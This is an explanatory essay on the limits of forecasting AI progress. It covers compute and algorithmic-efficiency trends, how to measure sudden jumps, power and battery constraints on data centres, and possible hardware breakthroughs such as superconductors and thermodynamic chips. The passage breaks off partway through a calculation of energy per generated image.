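# Unknown technological breakthroughs and the limits of forecasting AI progress

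## Trends in AI capability and what counts as a sudden change

AI forecasting estimates what AI systems will be able to do at future dates, and what they will cost to build and run. Most forecasters begin with measured trends. The central systems in the field today are large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by running the program over enormous amounts of text and other data, a stage called training. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Both use computation. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that more computation in training has consistently brought better performance. Forecasters can therefore extend the growth of computing power, spending and efficiency to estimate capability in a later year.

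Extrapolating from past trends assumes that nothing will disrupt them. A discovery in energy, materials, chip design or algorithms could abruptly make powerful AI cheaper, and extrapolation cannot predict when that would happen. Whether such a discovery would count as sudden depends on the trend one compares it with.

### The factors behind the trend

Effective compute is the computation that goes into building or running an AI system, multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use it. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new training method gets the old result with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled, and a developer who keeps the number of operations constant gains as much as from doubling it under the old method. Computation, in turn, is spending divided by its price. Put together:

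effective compute = (spending ÷ price of computation) × algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is the product of spending and computing performance per dollar, so their yearly growth factors multiply. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models (the most capable ones at any date) grows 3.5-fold a year, and that AI chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. The product is 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch measures separately. The match is partly luck, since the chip figure covers only the years since 2023 and the compute series starts in 2020.

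Training compute, chip performance per dollar and spending are the better-known factors. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fourfold to sixfold a year (90% interval). It estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 36% to 66% a year, based on twelve quarters of sales, with performance taken from specification sheets and many prices estimated. Spending growth varies by company. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that total compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, two leading developers.

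Algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined capability scores with data on training compute, credited software with the improvement that extra compute could not explain, and concluded that the same capability needs about six times less compute each year. The highest estimate, in the LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, is ten times that. One commenter calculated that the post's slopes at several capability levels implied a 16-fold to 26-fold yearly fall in cost. The commenter thought that this overestimated algorithmic progress, but that an alternative figure of threefold was too low. Part of the dispute is about what to count. Matching an existing capability level is easier than reaching it first, because a small model can learn from a large one's outputs.

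Price trends do not settle whether AI progress has been sudden. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from researchers at MIT, found that the price of achieving a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, falls fivefold to tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates a fall of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Both estimates combine the effects of better algorithms and cheaper hardware, and competition between sellers also affects prices.

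If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold, sixfold or sixtyfold, effective compute grows 15-fold, 30-fold or 300-fold a year. Any single quoted rate therefore depends on which efficiency estimate is used.

### Measuring a jump in years of trend

A jump is a sudden gain on some metric beyond what its past trend predicted for that date. The natural way to measure its size is by how long the past trend would have taken to produce the same gain. AI Impacts (2019), a research group, used this measure throughout its survey of abrupt progress in the history of technology.

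The arithmetic is short. A quantity that grows g-fold a year grows g^T-fold in T years. A discovery that multiplies it by k at a stroke therefore does the work of T years, where g^T = k. Taking logarithms,

T = ln k / ln g

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, to use a round number, then a tenfold jump equals one year of growth at the trend rate and a thousandfold jump equals three. If the price-performance of hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, towards the low end of Epoch's interval, then a tenfold jump in price-performance equals nearly seven years of growth (ln 10 / ln 1.4 ≈ 6.8).

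| Trend | Growth a year | Tenfold jump | Thousandfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 1.4-fold | 6.8 years | 20.5 years |
| Training compute | 5-fold | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Effective compute, round assumption | 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years |
| Effective compute, with sixfold efficiency gains | 30-fold | 0.7 years | 2 years |

If a new kind of chip cut the price of computation to a tenth overnight and budgets stayed the same, the drop would equal nearly seven years of normal progress in chip price-performance (5.8 years at Epoch's central rate of 1.49 times per year, and 4.5 to 7.5 years across its interval). It would equal only one year of growth in effective compute, because spending and algorithms were already pushing that up so fast. The discovery could therefore reasonably be called large or small, depending on which trend it is compared with.

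Thresholds that suit slow-moving technologies fit AI badly. AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it equals ten years of progress at the previous rate, and "large" if it equals a hundred. For hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year, ten years of progress is a 29-fold gain, which is at least imaginable. For effective compute that grows tenfold a year, it is a ten-billion-fold gain. The claim that AI has never had a substantial jump in effective compute would therefore be true almost by definition, and it would do little to reassure anyone whose plans would be upset by a jump of two or three years' progress.

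The method also has a correction for waiting time. AI Impacts takes the gain since the last data point, converts it to years at the past rate, and subtracts the years that actually went by. A century of standstill followed by a century's worth of progress in one day scores zero. (No subtraction is needed if k already measures the gain over the level that the trend predicted for that date, as in the examples above.)

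Recent chip data show why the correction matters and how easily it goes wrong. Epoch AI found that price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then climbed steeply as buyers switched to the Blackwell generation of chips from Nvidia, the dominant supplier. Chips bought in 2025 were on average 91% better per dollar than those bought in 2024. On the full trend of 49% a year, that is 1.6 years of progress in one year. It roughly makes up for 2024, when a 23% gain amounted to half a year of progress, so the 2025 gain was delayed progress rather than a sudden jump. But someone who had fitted a trend only to the flat period would have counted the 91% gain as eleven years of progress, subtracted the one year that had passed, and reported a substantial discontinuity. Eighteen months of data is too little to establish a trend. AI Impacts tried to guard against this error by having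 a researcher judge each case and by reserving "robust" for clear departures from a well-supported trend.

### Jumps, slopes and single tests

A jump raises the level of capability once, after which growth continues at its old rate. A change in the growth rate makes no difference at first, but its effect increases every year. The change in growth rate usually matters more for forecasts several years out, though the two are hard to tell apart in real data.

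The trend in AI capability is easiest to see in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score rises roughly in a straight line, so a gain in points can be converted into years of trend by dividing it by the average gain per year.

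Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight segments to the record scores up to December 2025. In the best fit, the rate rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. The faster slope is fairly secure, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18 points a year, compared with 6 to 11 before the change. The date is less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Because the segments had to meet, the fit could detect a change in slope but not a jump in scores.

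A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), dropped that requirement. It fitted eight shapes of curve to four measures of capability and tested each on data held back from the fit. On three of the four measures, two separate lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Capability jumped where the reasoning-model line begins, and that line rises two to three times as fast as the other.

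In an update using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that AI capability rose by 6 points a year before the first reasoning models and by 14 points a year after them. When OpenAI released those models on 12 September 2024, the new trend line stood about 4.7 points above the old one, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. Two years later the gap had grown to about 20 points, and the steeper slope accounted for more than three-quarters of it. A forecast that included the initial jump but kept the old slope would still have been far too low by 2026.

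The index has stayed close to its trend since then. The fitted trend gives 165 for early September 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166 according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. By mid-November two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped Epoch's index; the trend for that date is about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Small deviations from the trend mean little, because individual scores have shifted between editions by a point or so, which is nearly a month of progress at the present slope, and Epoch moved the index to a new statistical method on 4 November.

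The faster slope may also apply only to some kinds of work. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it. In November 2026, Epoch tried six models, including the two index leaders, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

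Scores on a single test can behave differently from the index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that are new to the player. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gives a best score of 0.5% at the March launch. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports 30.2% for the Anthropic model of that name, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports 62.7% for Astra. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a software wrapper that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory of the game, but the 62.7% is the figure comparable with the earlier scores.

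The ARC-AGI-3 score rose 125-fold in six months, from 0.5% to 62.7%, while the best ECI score rose by about seven points, exactly what the existing trend implied. Much of the contrast comes from how ARC-AGI-3 is scored. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, each level compares the number of moves a good first-time human player needs with the number the AI needs, and squares the ratio. A system that takes ten times as many moves as the human therefore gets 1% rather than 10%. If the gain came only from efficiency, the AI would have gone from about fourteen times the human's moves to about one and a quarter times, an 11-fold improvement. Efficiency was surely not the only factor, since a model that cannot finish a level gets nothing for it. Any test with a floor and a ceiling adds to the effect, because scores stay near zero while the problems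 are too hard, then rise quickly as steadily growing ability passes their level of difficulty. The test also launched only in March, so there is no earlier trend for converting the gain into years of progress. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 was real and fast, but it is poor evidence of a jump in general capability.

All these measures track progress over calendar time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, instead measures progress against inputs such as compute and research effort. Its safety plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability will not make large jumps as long as those inputs grow fairly gradually. Progress can still be fast in calendar time. A breakthrough that made computation a thousand times cheaper could leave the relationship between capability and compute unchanged, but compute would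 no longer be growing gradually, so the assumption would no longer rule out a large jump in capability.

### Breakthroughs with and without a name

Researchers have already described some possible breakthroughs and are working on them. One example is a room-temperature superconductor, a material that would carry current without resistance and without cooling. Nobody has made one, but the event is definite enough that a forecaster can consider how it would affect the cost of computing, ask physicists how likely it is, and assign a probability, even if a poor one.

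An unconceived discovery is one that nobody has yet described, so forecasters cannot assign it a probability by name. Before Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, no list of future energy sources could have included nuclear fission, and assigning probabilities to the listed sources more carefully would not have helped. Forecasters can still estimate the chance per year of a jump of a given size, from any source, by looking at how often past trends have broken.

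That estimate depends on the historical record, which may be misleading if the sizes of jumps have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are common enough to dominate averages and totals. Human height has a light tail, so adding the tallest person alive to a full stadium barely changes the average, but wealth has a heavy tail, and a single billionaire may own more than everyone else in the stadium combined. If technological jumps are distributed like wealth, a short record will usually contain none of the biggest ones, and forecasts based on its average will usually be too low.

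## Cheaper energy and better storage

AI runs in data centres, which use electricity to power their chips and to cool them. A discovery such as working nuclear fusion or a much cheaper battery could lower the cost of running data centres and supply power in places where developers cannot get enough of it in time. The saving on electricity bills would be small and is easy to calculate. The extra supply could matter more, but how much more depends on how scarce power is, and analysts disagree about that.

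### From the price of one input to the total cost

The cost share of an input is the fraction of the total cost of AI computing that goes on it. Suppose an input has a cost share of s and a discovery makes it k times cheaper. The rest of the cost, 1 − s, stays the same, and the input now costs s/k. Therefore

new cost ÷ old cost = 1 − s + s/k

The total cannot fall below 1 − s, however large k becomes. If an input accounts for a tenth of the cost, making it cheaper can save at most a tenth.

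Epoch AI publishes a cost model of a typical American data centre with 1 gigawatt (GW) of computing equipment. The total comes to $8.5 million a year per megawatt, or $8.5 billion for the whole site. It includes the price of servers and buildings, spread over their working lives with a charge for the cost of capital. The model assumes that the equipment runs at 71% of its capacity on average, that cooling and other overheads multiply its power use by 1.14, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The yearly electricity bill is then

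1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion

Electricity accounts for 7% of the total cost of computing, so if it were free, a developer with a fixed budget could buy about 7.5% more computing. Chip price-performance has recently improved by about that much every two months.

Servers and the network that connects them cost far more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the capital cost of 1 GW of server power at $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The cost model multiplies building costs by 0.13 to get a yearly cost, so the $14 billion becomes about $1.8 billion a year. Subtracting that and the electricity bill from the yearly total of $8.5 billion leaves $6.1 billion (72%) for servers, networking and smaller items such as maintenance and staff. Applying the model's factor for servers,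 0.24, to the $30 billion gives $7.2 billion, or 85%. The two Epoch estimates use different inputs and are not fully consistent, so 70% is a cautious round figure.

| New price of the input | Total saving if the input is electricity (7% of cost) | Total saving if it is servers and networking (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.5% | 35% |
| A tenth | 6.3% | 63% |
| Nothing | 7% | 70% |

A 10% discount on servers is worth as much as free electricity.

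Electricity's share of the total cost depends on how long the servers last. If they need replacing after three years, Epoch's total rises to about $13 billion a year and electricity falls to under 5% of it. If they last seven years, the total is about $7 billion a year and electricity's share is over 8%. Older figures are in the same range. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that energy made up 2% to 6% of the cost of developing four large models, including GPT-4, while researchers' pay made up 29% to 49%. Across a larger group of models, energy averaged 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy for the final training run.

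The formula slightly understates the saving because it holds everything else fixed. With free electricity, an operator could keep old, power-hungry chips running for longer, or choose a cheaper, less efficient cooling system. Cost shares also change over time. If servers became ten times cheaper, the total cost would fall to 37% of its old level, and electricity would make up 19% of what remained. An energy discovery would then save nearly three times as large a fraction of the total as it would today.

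### Power as a bottleneck

The formula assumes that developers can buy as much of every input as they want at the going price. This assumption fails when an input is a bottleneck, meaning that its scarcity limits how much AI computing can be built, whatever its price. Suppose developers have the money and chips for 60 GW of data centres but can find power for only 50 GW. Cutting the price of electricity to zero would not let them build more, because there would still be only 50 GW available. Another 10 GW of supply would raise the amount of computing by a fifth, but 10 GW beyond that would add nothing, because money and chips would then be the limit.

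Cottier and colleagues warned in 2024 that power could be hard to secure even though it made up a small share of costs. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that this has now happened, using data up to January 2025. It calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity and claims that the largest cloud companies cannot power all the chips they already own. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, new sites wait up to seven years for electricity.

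CSIS traces the shortage to the kinds of power plants the US has built. Nominal generating capacity grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW. But grid planners count only the part of each plant's capacity that they can expect during peak demand. They credit coal plants with 84% of their nominal capacity, onshore wind with 34% and solar with 13%. As wind and solar replaced coal, the capacity that planners could count on stayed flat or fell. This drew little attention while demand was also flat. Gas plants could fill the gap, but turbine manufacturers have orders stretching past 2028, so a project that orders a turbine now is unlikely to run before 2030.

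A December 2025 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho and three colleagues, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think (listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*). Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives Epoch's main reasons. American power generation has not grown for decades, but this does not show that the industry is unable to grow, because demand has not grown either and the real price of electricity has been roughly flat since the early 2000s. Energy is also cheap next to hardware, so companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power, even at a high price.

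The cost model supports that last point, because tripling the price of electricity would raise the total cost of the data centre by only 14%. Leaving the servers idle wastes about $6 billion a year, ten times the electricity bill. An operator should therefore be willing to pay several times the normal rate for electricity to start a year sooner.

Elon Musk's company xAI did much the same in Memphis, and each side uses the case as evidence. CSIS points out that long waits for grid power forced the company to rent mobile gas generators with far higher running costs than a large power plant. Ostrovsky points out that xAI had a 140-megawatt data centre working in 122 days. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), the site could at first draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, and xAI installed 422 megawatts of turbines. One rich company could clearly avoid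 the wait for grid power by paying for on-site generators. It is less clear whether the whole industry can do so, because turbine makers are already booked up for years.

Over a longer period, the US can probably build enough power for AI. Ostrovsky estimates that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. By CSIS's own count, the US added more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005. Recent growth also supports Epoch's view. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is hard to reconcile with a firm limit on power, though companies might have built even faster with more. Even if the power supply were fixed, AI computing could still grow somewhat, because the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year and operators can replace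 old chips with new ones.

Works in Progress attributes the problem to the process of connecting to the grid. Operators must study how each new plant or large customer would affect the network, and they take requests in the order they arrive. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. The queues exaggerate real demand because some developers request connections at several sites and build on only one. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. But speculative requests still take up study time and delay the projects behind them.

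A new generator that had to join the same queue would do little for several years, however cheap its electricity. The benefit would also differ by country, because more power would add little computing where power is already plentiful. Fortune (2025) reported that Rui Ma, a China technology analyst, toured the country's AI hubs and found that people there considered energy a "solved problem".

### How storage gets a data centre connected sooner

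Engineers build a grid to meet the year's highest demand, which may last only a few hours, so much of the equipment sits idle for most of the year. A new data centre that always runs at full power adds to that peak and may require new lines, transformers and power plants. One that can draw less from the grid during peak hours can use the idle capacity for the rest of the year and may not have to wait for those upgrades. A battery makes this possible without stopping the chips, by charging when demand is low and supplying the site when demand is high.

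Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, estimated how much new demand the American grid could take on those terms. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that cover 95% of the country's peak demand. For each area they took the highest summer and winter demand on record as the most that the system could serve. They then added a constant new load L to every hour, and counted any excess over the limit as energy that the new customers would have to give up:

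curtailment rate = (sum over the year of any excess above the seasonal limit) ÷ (8,760 hours × L)

Finally they searched for the value of L that gave a chosen curtailment rate on average over the nine years.

| Share of yearly energy given up | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with some reduction | Average length of a reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
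| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The reductions are mostly partial. In 88% of the affected hours, the new customers could keep at least half of their supply.

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips that major manufacturers had sold worldwide by 2025 would need about 30 GW, and Anthropic expects American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028. So the smallest amount of spare capacity in the table, 76 GW, would cover several years of planned growth in the US if AI got all of it. But this capacity can be used only once, and factories and electric vehicles will need some of it too. If AI's power use doubled every year from 30 GW, an extra 76 GW would be used up in less than two years.

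The estimate is also rough. Norris and colleagues did not model the transmission network, so lines near a particular site might overload even if the area has enough generation overall. They warn against reading the figures as the load that the grid could actually connect. However, the study also left out the reserves that utilities keep above the highest demand on record, which lowers its estimate.

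A data centre could also cut its demand without a battery. As Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* explains, a training run can save its progress, pause and resume later. Answering users' requests is harder to postpone, but operators can send them to another site, because the trip across the network takes much less time than the computation. Based on Epoch's total of $8.5 billion, giving up 0.25% of a year's output would cost a 1 GW data centre about $21 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of a year's delay.

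Few data centres have taken part in schemes that pay customers to use less electricity at peak times. Norris and colleagues attribute this to contracts that penalise interruptions, low payments, and programmes that grid operators designed for factories. Some of this is changing. Google already postpones non-urgent computing when certain grids are under strain, and since 2022 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has had a separate process for large customers that want to connect within two years. Ostrovsky remarks that if it were easy for data centres to adjust their power use, they would already be doing it. The remaining obstacles are mainly engineering, contracts and rules, so a change in policy might free up more power in the next few years than any discovery in physics.

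### What a tenfold fall in battery cost would change

Battery prices fell 98.8% between 1990 and 2024, according to Works in Progress. At that pace a tenfold fall takes about 18 years, so an overnight one would be far faster than the industry's past progress. Its effect on AI would depend on how many hours of storage a data centre needs.

Running Epoch's 1 GW data centre and its overheads for four hours would take about 4.6 million kilowatt-hours of storage. At an illustrative installed price of $200 per kilowatt-hour, that storage would cost $0.9 billion, or 2% of the $44 billion needed to build the site. Four hours is longer than the average reduction at the three lower curtailment rates that Norris and colleagues studied, though some events would last longer. A tenfold price cut would save the developer about $0.8 billion once, which would hardly change what gets built.

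The cut would matter much more to a developer building off the grid. A solar-powered site needs stored power for nights and spells of bad weather, and Ostrovsky notes that present battery systems run down after a few hours. At the average power use in Epoch's model, three days of storage would cost $11.7 billion, more than a quarter of the site's cost. A tenfold fall in the price of storage would reduce that to $1.2 billion. Solar power with several days of storage would then be a realistic main supply for a data centre, and its developer could avoid the wait for a grid connection.

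Building all this would still take time. A new kind of battery needs factories before anyone can install it in quantity, and the solar panels need a lot of land. Texas gives some idea of the pace once a product is on the market. Its batteries went from almost nothing in 2020 to a combined output of 8.6 GW in October 2025. That was fast for the power industry, but AI developers moved through several generations of chips in the same five years.

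### Working fusion and the time it takes to build

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Even a breakthrough that made fusion power cheap would lower the price of AI computing by at most 7%, the saving from free electricity, and probably by less, because customers pay for the delivery of electricity as well as its generation. Works in Progress found that regulated costs such as power lines made up 40% of the average household bill in one Texan utility's territory in 2025. If the same proportion applied to a data centre (large customers usually pay less for delivery), free generation would cut the total cost of computing by only about 4%.

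Fusion could do more as a source of supply. Planners credit existing nuclear plants with 95% of their nominal capacity at peak times, compared with 13% for solar. If fusion plants proved as reliable as existing nuclear plants, 1 GW of fusion would count for as much at peak times as about 7 GW of solar panels. Over decades, fusion could remove a limit on the growth of computing, particularly if cheaper chips had made electricity a larger share of the cost.

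None of this could happen quickly. The new generation of small fission reactors relies on physics that engineers have understood for eighty years, yet CSIS expects the first to be finished around 2030 and does not expect them to contribute significantly to American supply before the mid-2030s. Fusion is further off. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* says fusion, fission and advanced geothermal power all carry substantial engineering and financial risk, and that ordinary grid equipment is also scarce. A fusion plant feeding the grid would need the same transformers as any other plant, and Norris and colleagues report waits of two to five years for those.

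Data centres go up much faster than fusion plants would. Epoch AI found that the large sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. If a company demonstrated a practical fusion plant tomorrow, developers would probably finish several rounds of data centres before fusion powered any of them. Forecasters would have years of warning, and the new supply would gradually change the growth rate of computing.

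A sudden effect would require a power source that factories could mass-produce and developers could install on site, without waiting for the grid. Nobody has described a convincing candidate, though one may still be possible. Even then, the immediate gain in computing would be limited by the number of chips sitting idle for lack of power. If a fifth of all AI chips were idle for this reason, switching them on would increase computing by a quarter. Further growth would depend on making more chips or getting more computation out of each one.

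## New materials and new kinds of computing hardware

Getting more computation out of a chip mostly means using less energy per operation, because the heat a chip can shed and the power a site can draw are both limited. Conventional silicon could probably become a few hundred times more efficient. Several groups claim that other kinds of hardware could beat today's chips by a factor of 1,000 or even 10,000. Those claims rest mainly on simulations of small tasks, and even a real gain of that size would be much smaller by the time the hardware was running in a data centre.

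### Where a chip's energy goes

A processor contains billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches joined by wires. Almost all processors use a silicon technology called CMOS, in which a transistor uses energy mainly when it changes state. Each change also charges the attached wires, and the chip loses that energy as heat when they discharge. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical energy figures, given here in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

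| Step | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 0.15 pJ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 pJ |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1 to 10 pJ |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5 pJ |

Fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic that uses it. Chips limit this by reusing each number many times after fetching it. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation at full speed, so on these rough figures the arithmetic takes about a fifth of the energy. The share used by wires has grown over the decades because smaller transistors need less energy to switch, while a centimetre of wire still needs about as much charge per volt as it did in 2007.

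### How much room physics leaves

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends only on the temperature T and a constant of nature, k. At room temperature (300 kelvin) the Landauer limit is

k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

(Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, the value without the factor ln 2.) One operation on an H100 uses about 250 million times the minimum energy. The possible improvement is much smaller than that, because a single operation switches many transistors, and each needs perhaps ten to a hundred times the minimum energy to hold its state reliably against random heat.

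Ho and colleagues built a more realistic limit for conventional chips by adding the cost of transistors to the cost of wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" estimates how efficient conventional chips can become. It gives a plausible range to each quantity that affects energy use, such as the capacitance of the wires (the charge they take up per volt) and the number of switches in a 4-bit operation (30 to 3,000), and then draws many random combinations. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit operation should need about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which puts the limit at 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so limits of 40 and 1,000 times the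 H100's efficiency are both quite possible.

Lowering the voltage saves energy in the wires, where energy use depends on the square of the voltage. But at very low voltages, a transistor's "on" and "off" states differ little. At the theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts, about a twentieth of today's voltage, the "on" current is only about four times the "off" current. Ho and colleagues expect that correcting the resulting errors would use up the energy saved.

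At the recent pace of about 40% a year, a 207-fold gain in efficiency would take 16 years, or until about 2039. If only a 40-fold gain remains, chips would reach the limit around 2034. The estimate does not cover analog, optical or in-memory computing, or reversible circuits, which recover the energy in their wires instead of losing it as heat. These technologies make up most of the known candidates for a hardware breakthrough.

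### LK-99

All known superconductors need either very low temperatures or enormous pressure. In July 2023 a South Korean team claimed to have made one that worked at ordinary pressure and well above room temperature. Their material, LK-99, was a lead mineral with some of the lead replaced by copper. They reported that its resistance dropped sharply to zero at around 378 kelvin (105 °C) and that it repelled magnetic fields, as superconductors do. A small sample also partly floated above a magnet.

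Other laboratories could check the LK-99 claim quickly because the recipe needed only two ingredients, a lead sulfate mineral and copper phosphide. Kumar, Karn and Awana made a sample in New Delhi within about a week of the announcement and found no bulk superconductivity at room temperature (*Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99*, 2023). Timokhin, Chen and colleagues at the University of Manchester found no sign of it either (*Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99*, 2023).

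These failures did not explain the original measurements. Copper sulfide, an impurity in the Korean samples, did explain them, because its crystal structure changes at about the temperature of the supposed transition. *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O* (2023) reports tests on copper sulfide alone and mixed with LK-99, and concludes that this change most likely caused the drop in resistance. At the University of Houston, Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues reproduced every electrical and magnetic anomaly that the Korean team had reported and traced them all to the impurity (*Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*, 2023). Another group washed the copper sulfide out with ammonia and reported that the remaining material was a semiconductor that weakly repels magnetic fields (*The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution*, 2023). Physicists told Scientific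 American that ordinary magnetism could account for the floating (*The Superconductor Sensation Has Fizzled, and That's Fine*).

### What a real room-temperature superconductor would change

While the replications were still under way, the Nvidia physicist Sam Stanwyck discussed what would follow if the claim were true in The Decoder's *What LK-99 could have meant for HPC, quantum and AI*. He expected the first uses to be in the links inside supercomputers, because moving bits takes far more power than logic operations do. He thought the energy savings could be very large, but he did not expect a dramatic increase in available computing power. Quantum computers would still need extreme cold to suppress noise.

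The formula for wire energy supports his caution. It contains capacitance and voltage but no resistance, so a superconducting wire driven by an ordinary transistor would lose about as much energy per bit as a copper one. The heat would appear in the transistor. Superconductors are more promising for long links, where resistance weakens the signal and extra circuits have to restore it. Saving energy inside the processor would take new circuits as well as a new material.

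The material would also have to be practical. Scientific American points out that some superconductors stop working at high currents or in magnetic fields, and that brittle ones are hard to make into wire. The copper-oxide superconductors of 1986–87 are still awkward to use. Outside the chip, the gain would be modest, since modern grids lose only about 5% of their energy as heat.

IBM's Josephson project shows that conventional hardware can catch up while a new technology is still in development. A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors separated by a thin barrier, and it can switch faster than a transistor while using very little energy. IBM planned a computer based on these junctions but cancelled it in 1983. According to The Decoder, problems with the high-speed memory chip delayed the machine so long that IBM realised ordinary semiconductors would catch up. The project could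 fail even if the switches worked, because a computer also needs memory that can keep up with them.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. If a new technology is k times better than the current one today, and the current one improves g-fold a year while the new one spends D years in development, then

remaining advantage = k ÷ g^D

With silicon improving 1.4-fold a year, a 1,000-fold advantage over it shrinks to about 35-fold after ten years. That is still worth having, but it equals about 11 years of silicon's improvement rather than 20. Silicon's physical limit would eventually stop the advantage from shrinking further.

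Superconducting circuits have since found more specialised uses. In October 2026 the company Great Sky announced a superconducting neural-network chip that can monitor the plasma inside a fusion reactor at a million samples a second. According to the release, *Great Sky's High-Speed AI Chips Analyze Fusion Plasmas* (Business News This Week), the team has been developing the technology for over a decade. Controlling a reactor requires a small network that reacts very quickly, whereas a large language model needs billions of stored numbers.

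### Thermodynamic computing

Ordinary transistors and logic gates work at energies thousands of times above thermal noise, the random motion of electrons in a warm material. Berkeley Lab explains that this margin keeps results consistent but requires a lot of power. Thermodynamic computing uses this noise in the calculation, which suits tasks that already need random numbers, such as generating images.

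The best-known design comes from the startup Extropic and MIT. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, proposed a chip made of a grid of cells, each of which flips at random between +1 and −1. The values of its neighbours, x_j, determine the odds:

probability that cell i is +1 = σ(2β(Σ J_ij x_j + h_i))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, β sets how strongly the inputs outweigh the randomness, and J and h are numbers learned in training. After a few hundred rounds of flipping, the grid settles into patterns that J and h make likely, and the values of some cells form the pixels of an image.

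A single grid that has learned varied images tends to get stuck. It would have to pass through many unlikely patterns to get from something like an aeroplane to something like a dog, so independent samples take a very long time. Jelinčič and colleagues avoid this by chaining up to eight grids, each of which removes some of the noise from the image. With 70 × 70 cells per grid, 250 rounds and an estimated 2 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per cell update, the energy per image is

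8 × 250 × 70² × 2 fJ ≈ 20 billionths of a joule

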